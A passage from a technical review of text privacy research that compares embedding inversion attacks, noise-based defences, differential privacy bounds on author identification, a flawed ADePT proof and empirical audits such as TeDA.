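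The first search uses the prompt "tell me a story", and later searches use a prompt requesting a sentence similar to the best result so far. A separate correction model can then combine several results into a likely original. This model doesn't take the target embedding as input, so the same one works with every embedding model.

On 32-token web passages, ZSinvert reached a word overlap of 50 to 60 out of 100, well below vec2text at its best. Its results for email are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues inverted embeddings of the first 32 tokens of Enron emails and asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the embedding model. One email congratulated a colleague on a promotion to MD (managing director). Its reconstruction was garbled but kept the congratulations, the promotion and "MD".

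The highest leakage rate, 92%, came with the lowest word overlap, 21.6. For another embedding model, the overlap was 63.9 and the leakage rate was 86%. Paraphrasing accounts for part of this mismatch, since a reconstruction can reveal a promotion without repeating the original words. But "any information" is also a very lenient criterion, and a reconstruction that revealed only that the email was about work could meet it. Zhang and colleagues do not report a chance level, meaning how often GPT-4 would answer yes when the reconstruction came from an unrelated email.

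ZSinvert took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor, which would be convenient for an attacker with a few valuable targets. But a search that keeps 30 partial sentences and tries 30 continuations of each at each token can require nearly 29,000 embeddings for a 32-token text, so an attacker with a large stolen database might still prefer to train vec2text once.

Both attacks need access to the embedding model. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who lacks this access but has 8,000 leaked texts and their embeddings. The attacker trains a small adapter on top of a public embedding model until its output resembles the leaked embeddings. The attacker can then use this substitute to embed as much other text as they need to train an inversion model.

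The substitute helped, but the reconstructions remained rough. On OpenAI's embeddings of Wikipedia-based questions and answers, training on the leaked pairs alone gave a ROUGE-L of 0.14, and using the substitute raised it to 0.22. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and a perfect score is 1. Huang and colleagues report that the attack still identified attributes such as age, sex and disease from clinical notes with 80% to 99% accuracy. Sex is much easier to guess than disease, so each accuracy should be compared with its own chance level.

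### Adding noise to stored embeddings

A database owner can add random noise to every embedding before storing it. A moderate amount might stop an attacker from inverting the embeddings without disrupting search. Search works as long as relevant texts stay closer to the query than irrelevant ones, while inversion depends on much finer differences.

Morris and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to each number in GTR's embeddings. The table shows their results alongside the word overlap that Zhang and colleagues obtained with ZSinvert at the same noise levels. The retrieval score, NDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The two attacks were evaluated with different scores and test passages, so the useful comparison is within each column.

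| Noise level | Retrieval score | vec2text, BLEU | ZSinvert, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Testing against vec2text alone can overstate how well noise protects embeddings. A noise level of 0.01 lowers the retrieval score by 2% and removes most of vec2text's success. But vec2text was a static attacker, trained only on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy embeddings might make it more accurate. The same noise did not measurably affect ZSinvert, which has no inversion model to disrupt. ZSinvert weakened only at a noise level that also ruined the search. Even at that level, some of the remaining overlap between its output and the original text must come from common words that any two English passages share.

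The noise may still prevent word-for-word recovery, which ZSinvert seldom achieves anyway. It also prevents the attacker from confirming a guess, since even the correct text no longer has a cosine similarity of 1 with the noisy embedding.

Seputis and colleagues propose rounding as a simpler defence. Storing each number in eight bits, which allows 256 values, cut vec2text's BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments without affecting retrieval. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The attack model was again trained on unaltered embeddings, so these figures probably also overstate the protection.

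### Aiming the noise at chosen secrets

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (February 2026), Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues argue that adding equal noise to every dimension of an embedding, meaning every number in the list, is wasteful when a person mainly wants to hide something specific, such as an illness. In their method, SPARSE, the user lists the sensitive words. A program then compares sentences with and without those words to learn which dimensions reveal their presence, and SPARSE adds more noise to those dimensions than to the others.

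They measure leakage as the share of sensitive words that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they retrained the attackers on each defence's noisy embeddings, which makes the test adaptive. The table gives results for sentences from STS12, a collection for testing whether embeddings reflect similarity of meaning. The last column shows how well the embeddings do this.

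| Defence | Leakage to vec2text | Leakage to a word classifier | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 53.2% | 74.3 |
| Equal noise, ε = 10 | 22.3% | 32.7% | 60.7 |
| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19.3% | 29.6% | 65.3 |
| Equal noise, ε = 5 | 7.4% | 19.4% | 29.3 |
| SPARSE, ε = 5 | 4.3% | 17.6% | 34.1 |

SPARSE was modestly better than equal noise on both counts. Tsai and colleagues write that it was consistently better, but on STS14, another of their collections, it leaked more than equal noise at ε = 20, 30 and 40.

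The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of defence. The word classifier is a small network that predicts which words a text contained without reconstructing its sentences. It did worse than vec2text on clean embeddings, but at ε = 5 it recovered about four times as many sensitive words as vec2text from embeddings protected by SPARSE. Noise that stops an attacker from reconstructing a correct sentence can still leave plenty of evidence about individual words.

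The formal guarantee is weaker than the shared ε suggests. SPARSE satisfies metric differential privacy, but with a distance that depends on where it adds noise:

d(v) = √(Σ vᵢ² / (mᵢ + 0.000001)).

Here vᵢ is the difference between two embeddings in dimension i, and mᵢ is the weight that determines the noise there. If two texts differ only by 0.01 in one dimension with a weight of zero, their ordinary distance is 0.01, but the formula gives 10. At ε = 10, equal noise in every dimension limits the ratio of probabilities to exp(0.1), or about 1.1, while SPARSE allows exp(100). Tsai and colleagues describe the two guarantees as equivalent up to a constant, but with these settings the constant can be as large as 1,000, and it multiplies the exponent. In practice, SPARSE's guarantee covers little besides the dimensions that the program has marked as sensitive.

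Even for a chosen secret, counting recovered words can overstate how well a defence works. In one clinical example, the word to protect was "coronary" in a note about a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. The attacker reconstructed "an active male with myocardial infarction, congestive heart disease" from SPARSE's embedding. Tsai and colleagues count this as a successful defence because "coronary" is missing, but anyone who reads the reconstruction learns that the man has a serious heart condition.

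### Recovering what a rewrite removed

Vec2text recovers the embedded text. If a person privatises a review and then embeds the result, a perfect inversion returns the privatised review, which its readers may already have. The original words remain hidden unless they can be inferred from the privatised text, and vec2text does not test whether they can.

*Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that does. Its rewriting method, DAMPER, runs on the user's device and looks for phrases that are private in a particular field, such as a severe symptom in a medical question (the paper's example is "cough up blood", as opposed to "cough"). It rewrites those phrases with a language model, using the exponential mechanism to choose each token, and copies the rest unchanged.

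The attack uses GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on rewritten texts paired with the private phrases that DAMPER had replaced. The model receives the whole rewrite and a list of the substituted phrases, and must produce the originals. The attacker described in the paper's appendix reads the text, although the paper calls this an embedding inversion attack. The attacker is also adaptive, because it has trained on DAMPER's own output.

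Li and colleagues scored the attack on descriptions of legal cases, using ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. A high score would mean that the substitutes or the unchanged text around them reveal what the user tried to remove. They conclude that across a range of privacy budgets, DAMPER protected the phrases about as well as the other methods they tested. Vec2text's 92% doesn't measure whether removed text can be recovered, because nothing had been removed from the passages it recovered.

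A low score would be less conclusive, since a newer language model might infer much more from the same context than GPT-2. Some of the score may also come from learning which private phrases are common, since the legal training data contained only 142 types. Running the same attack without the substituted phrases would show how much they reveal beyond the context. DAMPER's search for private phrases also had an F1 score of only 67% on the legal cases. Some of its errors are harmless phrases marked as private, but any private phrase it misses stays in the text unchanged, where an attacker can read it.

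## How much a privacy guarantee limits an attacker

An attack score measures how well one attacker did. A stronger attacker might have identified more authors or recovered more words, and no number of failed attacks can rule that out. The inequality in a differential privacy guarantee limits every attacker, and how tight the limit is depends on ε. For author identification, the limit can be derived in a few lines from the definition of local differential privacy.

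### Naming the source of one document

Suppose ten employees have each written a complaint, and somebody privatises one of the ten and publishes the result, z. The attacker holds all k = 10 originals, x₁ to x_k, knows the rewriting method M, and considers each original equally likely to be the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is x₁ is

Pr(x₁ | z) = Pr[M(x₁) = z] / (Pr[M(x₁) = z] + … + Pr[M(x_k) = z]).

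Local differential privacy (LDP) keeps any two of the probabilities on the right within a factor of exp(ε) of each other. Each of the other k − 1 terms in the denominator is therefore at least exp(−ε) times the first one. Dividing the top and bottom by Pr[M(x₁) = z] gives

Pr(x₁ | z) ≤ 1 / (1 + (k − 1) · exp(−ε)) = exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + k − 1).

The same argument works for every candidate and every output, so no attacker can expect to name the source more often than this.

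| Candidates | Chance level | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |

These figures cannot be lowered, because an attacker can reach them against at least one procedure that satisfies ε-LDP. That procedure publishes the number of the true source with probability exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + k − 1) and otherwise publishes one of the other numbers at random. An attacker who guesses the published number succeeds exactly as often as the limit allows. For methods with the looser guarantee that includes a small δ, the limit rises by less than δ.

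The formula can also be used to choose ε. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) does this for two candidates, starting from the greatest certainty an attacker should be able to reach. With ten candidates, an ε of about 0.8 keeps the attacker's success at or below 20%.

### From documents to authors

In an authorship attack, the attacker usually doesn't have the original text. They have other writing by each candidate, from which they can estimate how likely author a is to write any given text x. The probability that a privatised text by this author comes out as z is then

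Pr(z | a) = Σ Pr(x | a) · Pr[M(x) = z],

where the sum runs over all the texts the author might have written. This is a weighted average of the probabilities Pr[M(x) = z]. Those probabilities all lie within a factor of exp(ε) of each other, so their averages for two different authors do too. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, with authors in place of documents, and the limit is the same. Collecting more of the candidates' writing gives the attacker a better estimate of Pr(x | a), but cannot push their success past the limit.

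The limit rises when the attacker has several privatised texts known to be by one person. Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) point out in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* that, by composition, m separately privatised documents have a combined privacy budget of up to mε. A reviewer who posts five reviews at ε = 1 under one pseudonym uses a budget of 5, which raises the limit among ten candidates from 23% to 94%. Igamberdiev and Habernal also mention joining all of a person's texts into one document and privatising it once. That keeps the budget at ε, but somebody who posts reviews over several years can't wait until the last one is written before posting any.

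### What a high score proves

Solving the same inequality for ε shows what a successful attack reveals about a method. If an attacker names the right author among k equally likely candidates with probability s, then

ε ≥ ln(s · (k − 1) / (1 − s)).

Meisenbacher and colleagues' adaptive attacker identified the right Yelp reviewer about 86% of the time after SanText had replaced the words. If we treat that rate as an exact probability and the ten reviewers as equally likely, the inequality implies that ε is at least ln(0.86 × 9 / 0.14), or about 4.0. The total privacy budget for each review in that test was ε = 417.

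So the attack does not contradict the guarantee, although it identified most of the reviewers, and no other attack on ten candidates could contradict it either. A budget as large as 417 guarantees almost nothing against author identification. If 417 were an ordinary LDP budget, the limit for ten candidates would be less than one part in 10¹⁸⁰ below 100%. The limit would fall to 50% only with about exp(417) candidates, a number with 182 digits.

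A test with ten candidates also cannot show how large the true ε is. The attacker scored 95% on the original, unprivatised reviews. Publishing a text unchanged has no finite ε, but that score proves only that ε is at least about 5.1. Any method with a stated budget above 5.1 would therefore pass this test, even one that fraudulently returned its input unchanged. With more candidates, the same success rate would prove a larger ε. For example, 95% success among 10,000 candidates would prove an ε of at least 12.

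### Unequal candidates and unequal distances

The candidates are seldom equally likely. If the attacker gives one of them a probability of p before reading the privatised text, the most they can give that candidate afterwards is

1 / (1 + exp(−ε) · (1 − p) / p).

Reading the text can multiply an attacker's odds on any candidate author by at most exp(ε). The limit on the attack's overall success rate therefore depends on how likely the most probable author was beforehand. One of the ten Yelp reviewers wrote 17.5% of the reviews. Compared with ten equally likely authors, this raises the limit from 23% to 37% at ε = 1 and from 45% to 61% at ε = 2. It also lowers the ε that can safely be inferred from an 86% success rate, from 4.0 to 3.4.

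How much an attacker can gain depends on how strong their suspicion is to begin with. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) shows that the possible gain is largest when the starting probability is 1 / (1 + exp(ε/2)). At ε = 2, an attacker who starts at 27% can reach at most 73%, while one who starts at 10% can reach at most 45%. Organisations choosing ε rarely know what attackers already suspect, so *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) proposes that they state the largest increase in the odds they would accept for each possible starting probability. For Gaussian noise, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) derives tighter limits than earlier work when the candidates are not equally likely at the start.

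Metric differential privacy, which SanText and the other word-by-word methods satisfy, gives a limit that depends on the distance between possible inputs. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage* (2019) replaces ε with εR, where R is the greatest such distance. With ten equally likely candidates and a metric ε of 2, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most 23% if the candidates all lie 0.5 apart and 94% if they lie 2.5 apart. The guarantee therefore protects a text among similar candidates but gives little protection to an unusual one.

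SanText's budget of 417 is of this kind. It is the sum of every word's ε, and each word's ε still has to be multiplied by a distance. If two reviews have the same number of words, and the words in matching positions are 5 apart on average, the guarantee permits a factor of about exp(2,085). It sets no limit for reviews of different lengths, so it would still hold if an attacker who had the ten originals ruled out nine of them by counting words.

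### DP-Prompt's formal budget

DP-Prompt does satisfy ordinary LDP if its user clips the language model's scores. Utpala and colleagues prove that its budget is

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T,

where n is the number of tokens generated, b₁ and b₂ are the lowest and highest scores that clipping allows, and T is the temperature. The factor of 2 arises because a different private text can change the probability of a token in two ways. It can move the token's own score from one end of the range to the other, which changes exp(u/T) by a factor of up to exp((b₂ − b₁)/T). It can also move the scores of the competing tokens in the opposite direction, which changes the sum in the denominator by up to the same factor. Composition over n tokens then multiplies the exponent by n. The appendix to the paper restates the theorem without the 2, but the proof printed below it arrives at the version given here.

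For a paraphrase of 100 tokens, with a score range of 10 and a temperature of 1.5, the budget ε is 2 × 100 × 10 / 1.5, or about 1,333. The permitted factor then has 580 digits, and the upper limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right author from ten is practically 100%. To bring ε down to 2 with the same length and range, the user would have to raise the temperature to 1,000. The best-scoring token would then be only 1% more likely than the worst, so the paraphrase would be a random string of tokens.

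Even this budget applies only when the scores are clipped. The headline runs with ChatGPT had to omit clipping, and Utpala and colleagues left the open models' scores unclipped too for a fair comparison. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer stores every score with limited precision, so the scores must have some bound. That is true, but the open models ran in a 16-bit format whose values extend from −65,504 to 65,504, and with that as the score range, 100 tokens at T = 1.5 give an ε of about 17 million. Real scores span a much narrower range, but a guarantee needs a bound that holds for every possible input, which moderate scores on some texts cannot establish. Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate an ε for ChatGPT.

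Utpala and colleagues tested clipping separately on two open models and found that it changed the attack scores only modestly, although there is no provable privacy budget without it. They set the clipping bounds to the lowest and highest scores on 5,000 further documents from each collection, so the bounds did not depend on the texts being protected. The largest effect was on StableLM-Tuned's paraphrases of film reviews at a temperature of 1, where clipping lowered the adaptive attacker's F1 from 0.46 to 0.37 and the sentiment classifier's from 0.67 to 0.60.

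The unclipped version has since become a baseline for comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, also ran DP-Prompt without clipping, to match how its inventors had evaluated it.

The theorem also requires that the language model was not pretrained on texts from the same distribution as the private documents. The proof compares what one fixed model would write for two different inputs, so it does not account for anything the model learned about the private text during pretraining. A model that has memorised someone's review might reproduce a sentence of it whatever the input, and clipping scores would not prevent this. Text written after the model was trained is safe from this problem. The IMDB and Yelp reviews in the experiments had been public for years, and Utpala and colleagues concede that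 the condition may not hold for them. They argue that the models are unlikely to have seen paraphrases of these reviews, and that copying a review word for word would have produced a high author-identification score.

### ADePT, a guarantee with a wrong proof

The privacy budget stated for ADePT was false, whereas the budgets discussed so far were correct but too large to guarantee much privacy. *ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) presented a method, developed at Amazon Alexa, for rewriting requests such as "buy me a ticket to Seattle". The method turns a sentence into an embedding, clips the embedding's length, adds noise and decodes the result.

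Clipping limits the length of every embedding to at most a constant C, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Laplace noise, however, must be scaled to the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between two embeddings' coordinates. Krishna and colleagues state in their proof that this sum is at most 2C, because that is the greatest distance between two points in a sphere of radius C. But 2C limits only the straight-line distance, and the sum of the coordinate differences can be larger.

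*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) disproved the claim with a two-dimensional example. It sets C = 3 and uses the points (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Each has a length of about 2.83, so clipping leaves both unchanged. They differ by 4 in each coordinate, for a total of 8, but the proof allows at most 6. With noise scaled for 6, the probability of an output can differ between the two points by a factor of exp(8ε/6). At a claimed ε of 3, the guarantee permits a factor of about 20, but the true factor can reach about 55.

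The error grows with the number of dimensions, n, because the correct maximum is 2C√n. Krishna and colleagues did not report n, so Habernal considered typical values between 32 and 1,024, for which the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the stated one. At the upper end, a claimed ε of 1 is really 32, which raises the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right one of ten candidates from 23% to almost 100%. Habernal also drew 10,000 random embeddings, clipped them and measured the distances between them. With unbounded embeddings of only 32 dimensions, almost every pair was further apart than the maximum in the proof.

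Habernal found the error by checking the proof, without ADePT's code or the trained model. He sketched, but did not run, an attack that would generate plausible requests, embed them and look for the ones nearest to the noisy embedding. Krishna and colleagues had attacked ADePT themselves. They trained a classifier on the rewritten requests and tested how well an attacker could tell which requests had been in the classifier's training data. The attacker did worse against ADePT than against an older word-replacement method. This comparison ranks the two methods but does not check either one against its stated ε, so it could not have revealed that ADePT's noise was too small.

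Correcting the noise did not remove every leak, because Krishna and colleagues had trained ADePT's encoder and decoder, without noise, on the same requests it was later meant to protect. *DP-Rewrite* (Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal, 2022) tested how the choice of training data affects the output. It used ADePT to rewrite voice commands at ε = 1,000, then trained a classifier on the rewritten text to recognise what the speaker wanted. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.94 when ADePT had been trained on the voice commands, and 0.20 when ADePT had been trained on questions about flights. In the second case, ADePT turned a request to play music into a question about how many people fly on a turboprop, nearly word for word from its training data. If the flight questions had been private, the output would have exposed one of them, regardless of how the noise changed the music request. DP-Prompt's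 condition on pretraining is meant to exclude this kind of leak.

Igamberdiev and Habernal later repaired both faults for their comparison with DP-BART. They also replaced the textbook formula for Gaussian noise, which is valid only for ε below 1, with one valid for larger ε. At ε = 500, a classifier trained on voice commands privatised by the repaired ADePT scored below 0.15, about as well as random guessing. It scored 0.65 when trained on the output of the best version of DP-BART and 0.98 when trained on the original commands.

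### When an attack can expose a false claim

An attack refutes a stated ε when it succeeds more often than that ε allows. Auditors usually work with two inputs instead of ten. They run the method many times on each, and the attacker has to say which input produced each output. Let TPR be the share of outputs from the first input that the attacker correctly attributes to it, and FPR the share of outputs from the second input that the attacker wrongly attributes to the first. Differential privacy requires

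TPR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ.

If a method claims ε = 1 with δ = 0, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most 2.7%. If the measured TPR is 10%, over enough runs to rule out chance, the claim is false and the true ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The same result would be no evidence against a claim of ε = 5. Attacks can therefore expose false claims only when the claimed budget is small. An attack on ADePT might have refuted a claimed ε of 1, but no attack could have refuted a claimed ε of 1,000, even though the proof was wrong for both.

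An attack also has to be good enough to find the flaw. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) explains why attacks are hard to use on complicated programs. The output may have so many dimensions that the auditor needs an impractical number of runs, and a successful attack shows that something is wrong without locating it. The paper presents a tool that checks the program's internal steps instead. It runs the program on two datasets that differ in one person's record, saves every output of the noise-adding functions during the first run, and feeds the same outputs back during the second. If anything else in the program then behaves differently, private data has influenced a step that was supposed to be independent of it. The tool also checks that the two runs' inputs to each noise-adding function are no further apart than the maximum the program declares.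 Given a suitable pair of sentences, a check like this would have caught ADePT's error.

The audit covered 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. The libraries release statistics, generate synthetic tables or train models. None of them rewrites text, but several of the mistakes could just as easily occur in a method that does.

- A function in SmartNoise clipped extreme values and then went on to use the unclipped data, so one outlier could change the result by any amount.
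- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the noise from the lower end of a variable's range and ignored the upper end. For a variable that starts at zero, it could add no noise at all.
- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two noisy procedures on the same column, each with the full budget, and counted the budget once.
- The Private-PGM library's version of an algorithm called JAM used half the correct sensitivity. The researchers who designed JAM had it right in their own code, and the error came in when the algorithm moved to the library.

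JAM shows that a correct proof does not protect against errors in the code. A clean audit does not prove the code correct either, because the tool tests only the dataset pairs and program paths that the auditor tries. Cebere and colleagues also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so each may contain more.

### Can a large budget still protect?

Researchers who use budgets in the hundreds or thousands can reasonably reply that the guarantee describes the worst case. It must hold for any two texts, any output and an attacker with unlimited knowledge, and real texts and attackers may be far less extreme. Igamberdiev and Habernal call ε = 250 "a very weak bound" but add that it could still give some protection in practice.

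DP-Prompt's formula shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. It assumes that at each of 100 steps, changing the private text would move the scores from one end of their range to the other. Two complaints about the same garage would produce much more similar scores. The attack results also suggest that the worst case is pessimistic. With clipping and a temperature of 1.5, the adaptive attacker with embedding access scored only 0.14 on StableLM-Tuned's film reviews, close to the chance level of 0.10, even though a score range of 10 and the maximum of 150 tokens would give an ε of 2,000. However, the sentiment classifier scored 0.51 on the same paraphrases, so they kept little of the reviews' information.

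Still, even small score differences between similar texts can make the guarantee weak. Suppose no score differed by more than 0.01 between ten reviews. Over 100 tokens at T = 1.5, the budget among those ten would be 1.3, which would limit an attacker's success rate to about 30%. If the scores differed by up to 0.05, the limit would be 99%. The actual leakage could be lower because the differences need not all point the same way, but the guarantee doesn't show whether it is.

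The reply therefore gives up what makes differential privacy attractive. If ε is 1,333, the only evidence that a paraphrase hides its author is that attacks have failed so far, as with a method that has no guarantee. Habernal cites Diffix, which had no formal guarantee. Its makers promoted it as a better alternative to differential privacy, but other researchers then attacked it successfully. An attack score is also an average. A score of 20% among ten authors could mean that the attacker is right about a fifth of the time for every author, or that they almost always recognise two authors and almost never the other eight. By contrast, the limit of 23% at ε = 1 applies to every output, including one from the author with the most unusual style.

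Smaller budgets are not currently practical for these methods. When Igamberdiev and Habernal tested DP-BART on Amazon reviews, a sentiment classifier trained on the output of its best version scored 0.82 at ε = 250 and 0.33 at ε = 100, which is worse than tossing a coin. They attribute this to the requirement that any two texts be hard to tell apart, which covers 10⁶⁰ possible texts of 20 words even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. They suggest applying the requirement only to the texts of people within one dataset, which would need much less noise. The strength of the guarantee would then depend heavily on how many people the dataset contains.

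## Turning attack success into an empirical ε

Because an attack's success rate implies a minimum ε, researchers can use it to compare methods with very different stated budgets on one scale. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li and colleagues do this with a test called TeDA (Text Distinguishability Audit). They apply it to six rewriting methods, including the three that produced the versions of the Boilerjuice review shown earlier.

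The idea comes from audits of simpler data. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2023) tested procedures that randomise one answer from a fixed list, such as a person's choice among 25 options. The attacker knows the procedure and guesses an answer that fits what the person released. For the procedure described earlier, which releases either the true answer or a random other one, the audit's estimate almost equalled the stated ε. For seven other procedures at ε = 2, the estimates were lower, in one case about a quarter of the stated value.

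### One trial with two candidates

Nobody can list every text that might have produced a given rewrite, so Li and colleagues give the attacker only two candidates. They draw one text at random from a collection and choose a second as a distractor, then toss a coin to decide which one to rewrite. The attacker sees the rewrite and both candidates and has to name the source. For each combination of method, ε and collection, they run 10,000 trials, with fresh noise in each. With DP-MLM, 10,000 trials took at most half an hour on one graphics processor, while a million took about 18 hours and showed the same trend.

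The text attacker is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model. It receives the rewrite and a numbered list of candidates, and must answer with only a number. The embedding attacker uses nearest-neighbour matching on all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings, with cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). Neither attacker is trained on the rewriting method's output or given information about how the method works.

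The distractor has a large effect on how hard the task is. If s is the first text, the probability of choosing x as the distractor is proportional to

exp(−λ · d(x, s)),

where d(x, s) is the cosine distance between their embeddings. At λ = 0 every text is equally likely. A positive λ favours texts similar to s, and a negative λ favours dissimilar ones. With more than two candidates, the distances to all the texts chosen so far count.

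The main experiments use λ = −10,000. At that setting, a text whose distance is greater by just 0.001 is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to become the distractor, so the distractor is nearly always one of the least similar texts in the collection. Li and colleagues want the attacker's task to be easy because an easier task exposes more leakage, and LDP has to protect even the most dissimilar pairs. A few unusual texts therefore probably serve as distractors repeatedly. The coin toss makes the distractor the source in half of the trials, so these texts count for much more in the average than their share of the collection.

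### From a success rate to an ε

If the attacker names the right one of k candidates with probability s, Li and colleagues prove that

ε ≥ ln((k − 1) · (s − δ) / (1 − s)).

Setting δ = 0 gives the earlier formula for what a successful attack proves. Auditors usually measure true and false positive rates in separate runs. Here, every wrong answer is a false positive for another candidate, so the success rate determines both and only half as many runs are needed.

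Ten thousand trials only estimate s, and the attacker may have been lucky. Li and colleagues therefore replace s with the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If that lower bound is p, the empirical ε for two candidates and δ = 0 is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A lower bound of 75% gives an empirical ε of ln 3, or 1.10, and one of 90% gives ln 9, or 2.20. If the bound is 50% or less, the empirical ε is taken as zero.

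Even an attacker who never makes a mistake gets a finite empirical ε. With a two-sided 99% interval, p after 10,000 correct answers is the 10,000th root of 0.005, or about 0.99947. The formula then gives 7.54, the ceiling Li and colleagues report. Arcolezi and Gambs's ceiling for the same number of trials is slightly lower, at 7.42, because they need confidence intervals for two rates and split the permitted error between them.

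Empirical ε rises faster as the attacker's accuracy approaches 100%. Over 10,000 trials, an attacker who is right 75% of the time gets an empirical ε of 1.04, one who is right 99% of the time gets 4.34, and a perfect one gets 7.54. The last percentage point of accuracy therefore accounts for more than 40% of the maximum score. A method that returned every text unchanged would also score 7.54, although no finite ε describes it. With a million trials, it would score about 12.1.

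### What the six methods gave away

The four collections are ATIS (questions about flights), SNIPS (voice commands), SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and Trustpilot reviews. The stated ε ranges from 0.1 to 2,500, except for DP-BART, which starts at 10 because it returns mostly empty texts below that. DP-Paraphrase is a reconstruction of Mattern and colleagues' GPT-2 paraphraser. The table summarises the results for the text attacker.

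| Method | Unit to which the stated ε applies | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|
| ADePT | sentence | close to 0, even at a stated ε of 1,000 or more |
| DP-BART | sentence | close to 0, even at a stated ε of 1,000 or more |
| DP-ST | subject-verb-object statement | between the sentence and token methods; tested on Trustpilot only |
| DP-Paraphrase | token | clearly above 0, but flat |
| DP-Prompt | token | much higher, rising with the stated ε |
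| DP-MLM | token | much higher, rising with the stated ε |

The embedding attacker and the trials with four candidates produced the same broad split. On ATIS, the ranking also held with random or similar distractors, although the values changed.

Li and colleagues attribute the split to the difference in units described earlier. For example, DP-Prompt and DP-Paraphrase divide the SNIPS command "listen to westbam alumb allergic on google music" into 12 tokens, while DP-MLM divides it into eight. At a stated ε of 250, composition gives the whole command a budget of about 3,000 with the first two methods and 2,000 with DP-MLM, but 250 with DP-BART. DP-Prompt returned the command unchanged at this setting.

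But units cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking stayed the same when Li and colleagues used the average sentence length to convert the token budgets on ATIS to sentence budgets. Two features of DP-MLM help explain its high score. *DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) puts the original sentence next to the masked one, so that the language model can choose a substitute close to the hidden word. In the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow" with the original alongside, and "A boy sat across the bench" without it. The implementation also leaves stop words in place, which explains why "so it had on" survived in the Boilerjuice review. The formal guarantee covers only the replaced tokens.

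ADePT's low score, by contrast, partly reflects a poor decoder. Igamberdiev and Habernal ran their repaired ADePT with no noise and compared its output with the input using BLEU, where 100 means identical. It scored 6 on SNIPS and 16 on ATIS. A version of DP-BART scored 54 and 69 under the same conditions. ADePT would therefore have hidden many of these texts even with no noise and so no privacy guarantee. Running TeDA without noise would show how much of each method's protection comes from the noise.

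DP-ST's score is the hardest to interpret. In *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) collected 13.4 million statements from public web pages and grouped similar ones together. The version that Li and colleagues used has 50,000 groups of about 268 statements each. DP-ST replaces each private statement with one from the nearest group, chosen using the exponential mechanism. In an example from Trustpilot, "I am really proud" became "i am proud for this".

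DP-ST's guarantee compares only statements in the same group. As with CusText, the replacement reveals the group at any ε. DP-ST turned the Boilerjuice review into "We have bottles on record" at ε = 250 and "Free sodas are typically held in records" at ε = 10, and both outputs kept the word "record". TeDA's distractors are as dissimilar as possible, so their statements will usually fall into other groups, where the guarantee doesn't apply. TeDA's empirical ε therefore fairly measures leakage to this attacker but doesn't test the guarantee.

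### Where the two attackers disagree

On ATIS, the text attacker matched DP-MLM's rewrites more easily than DP-Prompt's, while the embedding attacker matched them less easily. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two trials.

| | DP-MLM | DP-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | "moving from india to salt washing" | "the following restrictions are not included in the text" |
| True source | "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" | "explain restriction ap 57" |
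| Distractor | "what is bna" | "what is the latest flight from boston to denver that serves a meal" |
| Text attacker | right | wrong |
| Embedding attacker | wrong | right |

In the first trial, the rewrite kept the frame "from … to …" and parts of the place names, such as "india" for Indianapolis and "washing" for Washington. The text attacker could use these, but the meaning had changed from air travel to something like laundry, which misled the embedding attacker. In the second trial, the rewrite changed the sentence's form but kept the idea of restrictions. Li and colleagues conclude that the text attacker relies more on wording and the embedding attacker more on meaning.

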